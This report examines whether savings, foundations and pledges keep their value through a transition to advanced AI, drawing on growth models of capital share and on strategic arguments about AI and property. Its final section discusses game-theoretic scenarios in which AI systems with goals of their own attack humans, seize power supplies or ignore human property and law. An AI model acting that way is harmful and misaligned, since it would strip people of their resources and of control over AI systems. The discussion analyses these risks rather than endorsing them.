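# Whether wealth, institutions and commitments survive the transition to advanced AI

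## What has to carry over, and the terms used

Some people who expect artificial intelligence to transform the economy are trying to influence decisions that will be made afterwards. They save money for later use, set up organisations meant to last, or make pledges that would be hard to break. Economists, philosophers, donors and AI companies disagree about whether any of this will still have an effect by then. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) put the OpenAI Foundation's 26% holding in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at about $220 billion, and noted that the seven co-founders of its rival Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts that hundreds of billions of dollars in AI wealth will soon be easy to turn into cash, and that the money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb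 it. Some of it will probably go unspent for years, whatever its owners think about waiting.

Suppose a donor puts a million dollars into a fund in 2026. The trustees are to spend it when people decide how to treat AI systems or who may claim resources in space. Some AI systems may by then have interests that count morally. The donor expects AGI to arrive before these decisions, which would be made during the transition or after it. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, at least as well and as cheaply. The transition is the period from today's economy to one in which AI and robots do most of the work.

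That order is plausible enough to take seriously. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. An intelligence explosion is a period of this kind, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to force people to make many hard-to-reverse choices quickly. Their list includes both of the donor's questions, along with new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that depend on AI. They add that people cannot always leave such choices to future AI systems. Many important decisions also come before AGI, such as who builds it and under what controls, and a donor who waits gives up the chance to affect them.

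Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money for a long time in order to give more, or give better, later. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, credits the idea to the economist Philip Trammell and describes foundations that might hold their money for a century or more. The AI version usually involves a much shorter wait. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from the AI-transition research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue against treating AGI as a deadline for donors to spend everything. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, by contrast, urges large donors to give much more of their money sooner.

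### Five conditions

The million dollars will matter when the decision comes only if people survive (survival), somebody still honours the fund's claim (title), the fund keeps its share of total wealth (share), the trustees keep to the donor's purpose (purpose), and money or legal standing can affect the decision at all (leverage).

Human survival is the simplest of these and perhaps the hardest to quantify. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 contains a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If he is right, there is a 75% to 90% chance that people will be alive to spend the donor's money. His estimate is one executive's judgement, and there is no track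 record to check it against.

Legal title is only secure while other people honour it. A fund of this kind holds few physical assets. The donor's trustees have an entry in a manager's books, the manager has an entry with a custodian, and both entries depend on share registers and on courts willing to enforce them. Expropriation, the taking of property without adequate compensation by law or by force, would break this chain of claims, and Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. Milder interference could be enough to defeat the plan. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Bouchard cites, observes that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies; a government could end the wait without taking any of the money, by making the trustees pay it out early. A claim can also fail because the party that owes the money cannot pay. Anthropic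 told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in which case a policyholder with a valid claim could get little.

Analysts often express such dangers as a hazard rate, the chance per year of losing a fund or a legal claim. At a steady 2% a year, a fund has an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. A fund that only has to last through a short wait for AGI is therefore much safer than a century-long endowment if the rate stays constant. If most of the danger falls within the transition itself, a constant rate understates the risk to the short-term fund.

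Share takes more explaining, because a fund can grow enormously and still buy less of what the donor wanted. In an example from Bouchard that doesn't involve AI, $10 billion invested at 7% a year becomes $8.68 trillion after a century, an 868-fold gain. Today a donor can save a life in the poorest countries for $5,500 at most. If those countries become as rich as the United States is now, the price rises to about $7.5 million, more than 1,300 times as much. A donor who waited would then save about 1.16 million lives, while giving the money immediately would have saved at least 1.82 million. Bouchard concedes that the result is very sensitive to guesses about economic growth, so it is little evidence of whether waiting is better in general, but it does show why a fund's balance alone is a poor measure of what the fund can do.

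This report distinguishes between absolute and relative wealth. Absolute wealth is how much food, shelter, medicine and other goods a person or fund can buy. Relative wealth is how much they have compared with everyone else, and it determines who gets things that do not become more plentiful, such as a plot of land, a board seat or a legislator's attention. A saver who only wants to live comfortably after the transition needs absolute wealth, regardless of how much others have. The donor in the example wants influence, which depends heavily on relative wealth.

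The donor's share of the money in a particular dispute may matter more than their share of the world's wealth. Suppose the two sides in a dispute over the treatment of AI systems have $100 million between them today, so that the donor's million is 1% of it. If the fund triples while the rest of the money grows tenfold, the fund's share falls to 0.3%. The trustees could hire three times as many lawyers, but their opponents could hire ten times as many. The new AI fortunes that Ransohoff describes could have this effect even if nobody lost money, though they could equally add to the donor's own side. Relative wealth matters less in research. Forethought's podcast includes population ethics (the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people) among the neglected fields that cheap AI researchers could advance, and a sound result there would be just as valuable if a richer foundation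 had paid for ten others.

An endowment can keep all its money and still stop serving its original purpose. Value drift is the gradual departure of a person or organisation from the purpose it started with. It can happen when trustees retire and their successors have other interests, or when the donor's own views change. One remedy that MacAskill and Davidson discuss on the Forethought podcast is to hand control irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. This is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalises or prevents a later change of course. Such an arrangement is risky in a period of rapid change. A deed drafted in 2026 to benefit "AI systems" might fit badly with whatever exists ten years later, and trustees bound by its wording might have to spend the money uselessly.

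The last thing that has to carry over is leverage, the ability to affect decisions. Money provides it by paying for research, advocates, lobbyists and campaigns, and sometimes by buying the contested thing outright, as when an investor acquires part of a firm that mines asteroids. Legal standing, the right to bring a case or take part in a proceeding, also provides it, even to a small and poor organisation. All of these channels could close if a small group controlled the most capable AI systems, since that group might not need donors' money or answer to any court. The question could also be settled before a fund's trustees have spent anything. If hard-to-reverse choices come in quick succession, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's picture, that counts against a slow-moving fund as well as for it, because a committee that meets every quarter could miss all of them.

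### How the conditions combine

The fund needs all five conditions to hold, so their probabilities multiply. A donor who thinks each condition is 90% likely, given that the others hold, should put the chance of all five holding at about 59%. At 80% each, the chance is 33%.

Share is a quantity rather than a condition that holds or fails, so it makes sense to treat it separately. This example uses 85% for survival, which is inside the range that Amodei's estimate implies, and, purely for illustration, 70% for title, 70% for purpose and 50% for leverage. The product is about 21%. A simplifying assumption is that influence rises in proportion to share. If the fund's share of the relevant wealth then halves over the same period, its expected influence is roughly a tenth of what the same million would have had with every condition certain and its share unchanged. If the share doubles, its expected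 influence is 42% of that baseline. The share would have to grow almost fivefold to make up for the other risks.

Much therefore depends on investment returns. On the Forethought podcast, MacAskill and Davidson say a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times the original stake. (Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) If total wealth rises fivefold over the same period, a tenfold return only doubles the fund's share of it. A hundredfold return would raise that share twentyfold, and the donor could then accept quite pessimistic estimates for the other factors.

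The conditions are not independent, so each percentage has to assume that the earlier conditions have held. Two conditions that are each 50% likely will both hold 25% of the time if they are independent, 50% of the time if they always hold or fail together, and never if one holds only when the other fails. Survival and title are probably positively correlated, because people are more likely both to be alive and to keep their property if AI systems respect human law. A donor who multiplies two pessimistic stand-alone guesses therefore counts the same danger twice. Title and share may be negatively correlated, because the assets that gain most in the transition are likely to be stakes in AI companies, which a government would tax or nationalise first. Purpose and leverage can conflict, because a rigid deed that prevents drift also stops trustees from using an opportunity that its author did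 not foresee.

### Money, capital goods, organisations and pledges

Capital means everything productive except labour, such as factories, chips and land, together with the financial claims on it. Money is the part of capital that people use to buy the rest. The difference could matter during the transition, because someone with cash has to find a seller of AI labour and depends on the currency keeping its value, while someone who owns a data centre can use it to run AI systems directly. However, a data centre is in a fixed place, so the authorities can easily find it.

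An organisation can have influence with hardly any wealth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusually clear example. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors but carries no economic rights. A company belonging to the co-founders receives a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, also without economic rights. The holder's wealth hardly affects this kind of influence, which depends on whether courts uphold the voting rights, whether the trustees stay true to the trust's purpose, and whether Anthropic is still an important company when the decisions are made. If rivals had overtaken it, even secure control would leave the trustees with little to decide.

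Of the four, pledges are the easiest to make and the most vulnerable to people changing their minds. In 2010 a number of very rich Americans signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to donate most of their wealth to charity. More than a decade later, Fortune (2026) carried an assessment that follow-through "looks underwhelming". The pledge is not legally binding, so a signatory who keeps the money risks nothing worse than embarrassment. An irrevocable transfer to a foundation is better evidence of what will happen to the money, because the donor gives up real control on the day of signing.

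### OpenAI's warning to investors

OpenAI's own terms of investment once raised doubt about whether ownership would keep its meaning. When it created its for-profit arm, all investors and employees signed an agreement that put the company's mission first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake (OpenAI, 2019). heise's *Investments are donations* reported that the company's web page about its structure later warned investors that they could lose everything and would be wise to think of their investment in the spirit of a donation. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* quoted OpenAI's warning that it was hard to tell "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

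The wording expresses uncertainty and does not predict that money will be worthless. Risk notices also protect the companies that issue them. Investors were not put off. NDTV's article mentions a funding round, led by the Japanese group SoftBank, that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The arrangement that the notice was part of has since changed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company announced in October 2025 that its for-profit arm was now a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission.

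Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also imagined an outcome in which ownership would be worth almost everything. He said that if OpenAI built AGI, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning all the value anywhere that something sent from Earth could ever reach. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi sets that remark beside the warning about money. Other writers are similarly divided. Some expect capital to matter more than ever, because its owners could buy machine labour and would no longer need to hire people. Others expect that AI systems or those who control them will ignore ownership claims, that governments will tax the claims away, or that events will make them irrelevant.

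## Growth models: what capital would earn if machines did all the work

A fund keeps its share of total wealth only if it grows as fast as everyone else's wealth. That depends on what capital earns, who saves the earnings, and the capital share, which is the fraction of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. In rich countries the capital share has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. In the standard growth models of full automation, it rises much higher, and in many of them almost all income eventually goes to owners.

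### Hammers and hands

A workshop with ten carpenters gains a lot from its tenth hammer and very little from its thirtieth. The owner of the thirtieth can't charge much for it, while the carpenters are now scarce relative to hammers and can ask for more pay. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell (the economist whom Bouchard credits with patient philanthropy) and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, uses a similar example to explain why saving by the rich has so far tended to raise wages. It responds to Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing until something like a large war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulation lowered the return on capital and so corrected itself, but is probably right about the future. A robot that can do the carpenter's job doesn't need a carpenter to use it,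 so the thirtieth robot can be nearly as useful as the tenth.

Economists usually express this with a constant-elasticity production function. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a two-layer version, of which the simplest form is:

Y = [aK^θ + (1 − a)L^θ]^(1/θ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The exponent θ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, the number that measures how easily capital can replace labour. If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, the capital share is a(K/Y)^θ. The ratio of owners' income to workers' income is easier to calculate with:

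capital income ÷ labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^θ

When σ is below 1, θ is negative and extra capital shrinks this ratio. When σ is above 1, extra capital raises it.

Suppose the capital share starts at one third, so owners receive one dollar for every two that workers receive. Capital then grows a hundredfold while labour and technology stay the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, θ is −1 and the ratio of owners' income to workers' income falls by a factor of 100, to one dollar for every 200. The capital share drops to about 0.5%. If the elasticity is 2, θ is 0.5 and the ratio rises tenfold, to five dollars for every one. The capital share rises to about 83%.

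| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Wages | Total income of owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | down 98% |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times | 4 times | 40 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 98% | 34 times | unchanged | 100 times |

Wages quadruple in the row for an elasticity of 2. A worker with no savings is far better off in absolute terms, but the owners' income grows ten times as much as the worker's.

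Past estimates of the elasticity mostly fall below 1. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run figure between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9 but fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two methodological problems. Even at 0.87, the hundredfold increase would cut the capital share from 33% to about 20%. The share has not collapsed in practice because better technology has let each worker use more machines. Trammell and Patel, who cite the Knoblach review, add that inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck.

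These numbers all come from economies in which people had to run the machines, so they are good evidence against Piketty's history but weak evidence about an automated economy. Growiec and colleagues' model allows for automation by separating production into two layers. In the outer layer, production always requires both physical capital, such as a factory, and cognitive work, such as the instructions for running it. In the inner layer, the cognitive work comes from people or from AI. AI complements human thinking while it is a tool, but becomes a substitute once it can carry out every essential task alone. Human work then earns a shrinking share of total income.

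"Every essential task" is a demanding condition. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of tasks with weak links, in which the slowest task limits total output. If even a few of these tasks still need people, labour can remain a bottleneck after machines have taken over most of the others, and the economy stays closer to the first row of the table than its technology would suggest.

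### Who would own most

A high capital share benefits owners as a group. L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that AI would also make each dollar more powerful and protect those who are already rich. Talent is hard to buy today. Rich people often can't tell who is good, there are few outstanding people to hire, and many of those care more about their own projects than about pay. This is why the Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, could beat the well-funded Samuel Langley to powered flight. AI would remove most of these obstacles, because anyone who can pay for the chips can run a copy of the best AI researcher. A venture capital fund might launch hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. L Rudolf L concludes that people with significant capital when AI reaches this point would have a permanent advantage.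 The revised version, *The Intelligence Curse*, describes a future in which people attribute someone's high standing to an uncle who worked at OpenAI.

The essay is convincing about what money could buy but less convincing about who would win by spending it, because in a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign the same sum would buy just as much for the other side.

L Rudolf L mainly worried that states would lose their reasons to care about people, but many readers took the essay for a forecast about personal wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* restates that forecast in its simplest form. If everybody has equally good AI investment advisers, everybody earns the same rate of return and the ranking of rich and poor stays fixed. A fund with a millionth of the world's wealth would then keep its millionth, as long as it didn't spend faster than other owners.

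Trammell and Patel expect fortunes to diverge instead. They say inequality would settle at a high level only if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and had no shocks to their wealth. They leave taxes and shocks aside and argue that saving rates and returns will differ.

Differences in saving matter much more when returns are high. Suppose two owners begin with equal fortunes and both earn an illustrative 30% a year. One saves 90% of that income and the other saves 60%, so their fortunes grow by 27% and 18% a year. After 30 years the first fortune is about 1,300 times its original size and the second about 143 times, a ratio of roughly 9 to 1. The second owner is much richer than before, but that owner's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to a tenth. After about 19 years, the first owner also spends more each year than the second.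 With a 5% return and the same saving rates, the ratio would be only 1.5 to 1 after 30 years and would take about 150 years to reach 9 to 1.

Wages have so far given families a way to recover after one generation loses their wealth. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, an heir who spends the family fortune could hardly ever recover it. They therefore expect families to invest in ways to restrict their descendants' spending, such as trusts that pass on wealth without the right to spend it quickly. Families that manage this would grow richer relative to those that don't.

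Trammell and Patel expect foundations and charitable trusts that spend slowly to gain as well. American law generally makes foundations pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, which they call close to meaningless if returns are many times higher. The payout would indeed do little to slow a foundation's growth, but it would still leave the foundation poorer relative to investors who spend less. A foundation that earns 30% and pays out 5% grows by 25% a year. After 30 years, it has about 70% less than an investor who started with the same amount, earned the same return and spent nothing. It keeps its relative position only if other owners spend about the same share of their assets.

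Attitudes to risk would also affect who ends up owning the capital. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to stake on a favourable gamble to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the fastest typical growth over many gambles. If a coin pays even money and lands in the investor's favour 60% of the time, the Kelly stake is 20% of current wealth on every toss. After 100 tosses with 60 wins, an investor who follows the rule has 7.5 times the original sum, while one who stakes 2% each time has gained 46% and one who stakes half has lost 97%. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

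"In the end" could mean centuries, so the theorem is little help to trustees who expect to spend the money within 20 years. Trammell and Patel advise people who are not yet among the richest to take unusually large risks, and warn that most who do will go bust. A donor who followed this advice would probably have nothing left when the decision came, though the rare donor who succeeded might control a great deal of money.

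Returns may also differ because investors have unequal access to private firms, which is harder to avoid. Much of each year's growth comes from young firms that expand very fast while still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. They link the rise to intangible assets such as unpublished technology. A large investor can pay experts to examine a secret design, but a small one has to guess and will offer less, so the firm has little reason to sell shares to the public. AI could widen the gap in access by making secrets more valuable, or narrow it by making them easier to assess.

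Trammell has since sounded less worried about access to investments. In a June 2026 interview, he told Patel that private firms make up well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. He guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon. Small funds can buy shares once a company lists, but earlier investors will already have taken the gains from its growth while it was private.

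Ordinary families own few of the assets likely to do well in this kind of economy. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, usually their own home. A cheap house is not used to make chips, robots or energy, and the very rich will not bid for it. Most of its price reflects an ageing building or the advantage of living near other people, rather than the land itself. Trammell and Patel point out that the median American house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture, land that a solar company might one day want. Shares are more likely to do well, but their ownership is much more concentrated: the wealthiest 1% own 54% of the public stock that American households hold, and the bottom half own 1%.

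*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which some households earn persistently better returns than others. With no redistribution, the richest 1% end up with about 24% of household wealth and the richest 10% with about 53%, much as in rich countries today. Wealth doesn't concentrate further because wage earners keep buying shares, and because some households die out each year and are replaced by poor new ones. Trammell and Patel expect both effects to weaken, since wages would matter less and heirs would inherit fortunes they could not easily squander. If they are right, Wossnig's moderate figures apply to an economy still some way from full automation.

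### Whether returns would stay high

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise the capital share but doubts that it would approach 100%. Albrecht (2026) explains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that people add to their capital only while the return covers depreciation and their own impatience to spend. For the labour share to fall to zero without labour becoming worthless, the return has to stay above that level however much capital exists. A shortage of one input, such as land, could push the return below it and end the accumulation. Albrecht also argues that fast progress raises the required return, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. With 30% a year for depreciation and 3% for impatience, capital would have to earn 33% a year indefinitely.

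The formula from earlier in this section shows that he has a point. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and capital is initially worth three years of output, so that it earns about 11% a year before depreciation. As capital accumulates, this return falls towards a floor of 3.7%. If owners need 8% (5% for depreciation and 3% for impatience), they stop adding to the stock once it has roughly tripled. The capital share is then 46% and never reaches the 83% in the table. Easy substitution therefore isn't enough to produce the extreme outcome. Capital would also have to become a little more than twice as productive to keep its return above 8% forever, or about nine times as productive to keep it above 33%.

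AI might well bring improvements of that size. When robots can build more robots, capital no longer needs workers to build or operate it. Albrecht agrees that cheaper, self-replicating machines would make endless accumulation more likely, but he disagrees with Trammell and Patel about whether the effect would be strong enough. His point about obsolescence is also weaker than the 33% makes it seem, because the hurdle is a percentage of a machine's price. If new machines get 25% cheaper every year, owners lose a quarter of the value of their old ones each year, but the amount a new machine has to earn to be worth buying falls at the same rate.

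Falling prices create a different problem for savers, which Trammell raised in the interview with Patel. If one robot can turn into 100 within a year, the return measured in robots is almost 10,000%. But if the price of a robot falls by 99% relative to a concert ticket over the same year, the owner can buy only as many tickets as before. Rapid growth in the number of machines therefore doesn't guarantee the fund a high return. Its return depends largely on whether its trustees want to buy AI research, which would become cheap, or something whose supply doesn't grow.

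Albrecht's objection weakens the claim that workers' share vanishes more than it weakens the case for saving. He allows that the capital share could reach 70% or 80%, which would still roughly double the owners' part of national income. But if workers still earn a substantial income, they will save some of it, and their new savings will keep reducing the share of wealth that existing owners hold.

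### What would stay scarce

Labour might also stay valuable because people want work done by other people. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson notes that 81% of the US population worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later. New and better-paid kinds of work replaced farming, including some that nobody could have foreseen. He expects people to go on preferring human podcasters, artists and lovers to machines, however good the machines become. He also wonders whether it matters who owns the robots once everyone's material wants are satisfied. Ownership may not matter to people who need only absolute wealth, but the donor's influence depends on relative wealth.

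Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, makes a more precise version of the case in *What will be scarce?*. He predicts that spending will shift to a "relational sector" of goods and services valued partly because a person made or provided them. Most jobs in it would not be performances. Machines might do all of a doctor's paperwork and tests, for example, while patients pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person. In an experiment Imas described to Patel, people bidding real money valued a unique art print much more highly when a person had made it than when an AI had. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot and that of the AI print did not change. This suggests that people were paying for a connection with one artist. The experiment gives only limited support to the idea of a large relational sector, because much of the premium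 disappeared once the print was no longer unique.

Trammell himself has shown how powerful a mild taste of this kind could be. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which he wrote, gives an example in which machine goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human work can add at most one:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is now the quantity of machine goods and L the quantity of human work, which stays at 1. In a competitive market, the price of each good reflects the satisfaction that one more unit brings. When K is also 1, people spend 91% of their money on machine goods. That share falls to 48% at K = 5 and about 1% at K = 10. By then machine goods are so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to workers, even though people could live happily without their work.

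He does not expect this to happen, because human work would not be the only thing in limited supply. People would also spend money on natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths and patented products. Today mining alone makes up 1.2% of US output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%. Some buyers might also never have enough capital. A wealthy philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible would always have a use for another machine. By saving more than everyone else, one such person could eventually drive the capital share towards 100%.

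Time is another limit. A concert takes up an evening, and people might turn down a free ticket if they could spend the evening on something much better that machines had made.

Trammell relies most on the invention of new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, the share of spending that goes to singers is still negligible, because inventors kept coming up with things like cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola controls the supply of its original drink and can keep it scarce, but the drink's share of US soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth as competitors brought out alternatives. Trammell also cites work by the economist Joachim Hubmer on American spending. Richer people spent more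 of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, and capital goods got cheaper, both of which should have helped workers. The labour share still fell, because new technology kept creating new uses for capital.

The argument from new goods is the most persuasive of these because it explains why abundance has not made machines worthless so far. But it relies on an analogy between people and products. Nobody minds much if a better drink replaces cola, but people may feel differently about replacing a doctor or a friend. Trammell concedes that even an enormous effort might never produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi play football. In that case, most of the income could go to a few stars, and typical wages would still shrink as a share of the economy. Imas says economists lack data on what people would pay for human involvement and that individual forecasts are not very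 useful.

Some of Trammell's scarce goods are ones a donor might buy, such as legal services, marketing and political persuasion. He calls them contest goods, because their value depends on how much one side has compared with the others. Contests differ in how much they reward the bigger spender. In a legal dispute, extra lawyers may add nothing beyond a certain point and the better case wins, so a fund with 0.3% of the money could still succeed if that pays for a thorough case. In a war, the side that spends most may win almost automatically, and a small share would then be worth nothing.

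Returns also depend on which kind of capital is scarce. If machines make labour plentiful, value should move to the next bottleneck, which someone who owns "capital" in general may not own. Computing shows how quickly this can change. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, according to work by the economist Charles Jones that Patel mentions. The value of each new transistor fell so much that the growth in quantity didn't make up for it. AI may have reversed this trend for now. Patel says renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs more than it did three years ago, although better chips have come out since.

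Growth models differ on where the bottleneck will be. Growiec and colleagues expect it to be chips and robots, because software is easy to copy and physical equipment is not, so the share of income going to chips and robots rises towards 100%. Wossnig separates the ordinary return on robots from the fee that the owner of an AI model can charge for its use, and finds that the lasting surplus comes from the fee. He puts this surplus at about an eighth of output in most runs, and it could approach half if AI companies gained enough pricing power. The difference between the two results comes largely from assumptions about competition. If rival developers can all offer similar models, fees will be low and the money will go to whoever owns the hardware. If one developer dominates, the owners of its model could take much of that money. Trammell and Patel note that railway builders received less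 of the growth that railways produced than the people who used them to trade goods.

A saver who doesn't know which asset will become scarce can spread the money over many. This protects against a bad guess but gives up the extreme returns from a good one. The hardest case is a bottleneck that nobody can buy yet. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay cites the blogger Beren's argument that rapid transitions create new forms of capital which existing owners largely miss.

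### Ownership as an assumption

These models calculate what capital would earn and assume that its owners could still collect it. Trammell and Patel assume equal tax rates and no shocks to wealth in their spiral, and they regard a global tax on capital as the main way to stop it. Growiec and colleagues use one number for the share of a country's capital that foreigners own and another for the share of its AI. They note that the same equations apply if autonomous AI systems own those shares, because citizens lose the income either way. Wossnig also uses a single number to set who owns the AI. He finds that foreigners gradually acquire about 70% of the capital of a country that imports AI, or almost all of it if the fee grows with automation. This result depends on courts and governments letting foreigners keep that capital.

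Imas told Patel that neither his models nor Trammell's contain any political economy. That is reasonable for economists who want to isolate one mechanism, but it means the models leave out much of what a donor needs to know. Thompson finds it odd to imagine that AI could become fantastically capable while people still controlled it and property laws stayed much as they were in 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of the AI, and he expects ideas about property to change considerably if machines do bring abundance.

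The growth models therefore supply only one factor in the earlier calculation, the fund's share of wealth if its claim survives. That factor could be large. If a fund can expect to triple its share over the transition, waiting could preserve its expected influence even with only a one-in-three chance that anyone still honours the claim, provided the other conditions hold.

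## Strategic arguments: would AI systems honour human property?

AI systems that could do all the work might also be able to take the capital that people live on. The growth models leave this possibility out, but several writers have tried to explain why such systems would let human owners keep what they have. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson published an early attempt, *Prefer Law to Values*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. It described a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought they had missed the bigger picture. People who had to emigrate, he argued, would look for a country that needed their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept crime down, rather than read surveys of its inhabitants' values. Retirees might not care about the demand for their skills, but they would still want protection from theft.

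Hanson expected humans to be in the same position as the retirees once robots became vastly more capable. Humans would need the robots to obey the law, whatever else the robots valued. He added that the robots would have to use the same law among themselves as with humans. Breaking a law they relied on for their own business would presumably hurt them, whereas they could easily drop a separate law for humans. Hanson didn't explain why the robots would stick to a single law. He also recognised that newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law, or revolt if they were unhappy enough.

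He expected humans' "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable place in the robots' world, though not a central one. That would be enough for a saver who needs only absolute wealth, but not for the donor.

### Why AI systems might leave owners alone

In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel argues that once AIs outcompete people, everything humans own will depend on today's laws and contracts surviving. He thinks AIs will keep to them if that is the easiest way to get what they want. Humans would have a lot to offer at first, since they own the chips, factories and power stations. An AI-run company could build its own industry in a desert, but it would grow faster by leasing car factories from people, and would outcompete any rival that built in the desert.

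Later, Patel suggests, AIs might support humans as taxpayers support pensioners. An American with a six-figure income pays about 20% of it to old people, mostly strangers, because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse. At a tax rate of 99%, more people might leave. The comparison omits that pensioners are protected by their right to vote and by taxpayers' expectation of growing old themselves. A commenter on Patel's essay adds that groups that lost economic power have rarely kept political power, citing the European aristocracy.

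A legal scholar and a philosopher, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to work out when peace would pay. Under current law an AI system is its developer's property. The developer can delete it, retrain it or take whatever it earns, and the state will help. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with goals of its own would therefore have a strong reason to strike first, and that humans who expected this would too. They illustrate the situation with made-up payoffs:

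| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would not solve it, because after a successful attack no court would be left to punish the winner.

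Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. People and AIs could then make many small deals that ordinary courts can enforce. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and trade can continue, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than the attack would have brought.

This calculation ignores discounting, the lower value placed on gains that come later. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more deals. That is true only if the discount is very small. Putting off an attack by one round gains 3 and delays a prize of 5,000, so it is worthwhile only if the discount is below 0.06% per round. With one deal a day, this allows a discount of about 20% a year. With one deal a year, the limit is 0.06% a year, which would require an extraordinarily patient AI. The payoffs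 are only schematic, but they show that peace depends on how much trade there is compared with how much there is to steal. On this reasoning, people who own a great deal and have little to sell are the least protected.

Human labour therefore has to stay worth buying, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. They think it could, even if AIs were better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because her half-hour is worth $500. An AI short of chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers. An AI short of energy would not, because keeping the workers alive would use more energy than if the AI did the job. It would also have a reason to seize the world's power supply.

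Peace in the model also requires that neither side can foresee a last round. If everyone knew when people would run out of useful work, each side would have a reason to attack before then. Even when both sides would gain most from trade, a side that expects an attack should attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant AI systems the rights early, while doing so is a sacrifice that convincingly signals peaceful intentions.

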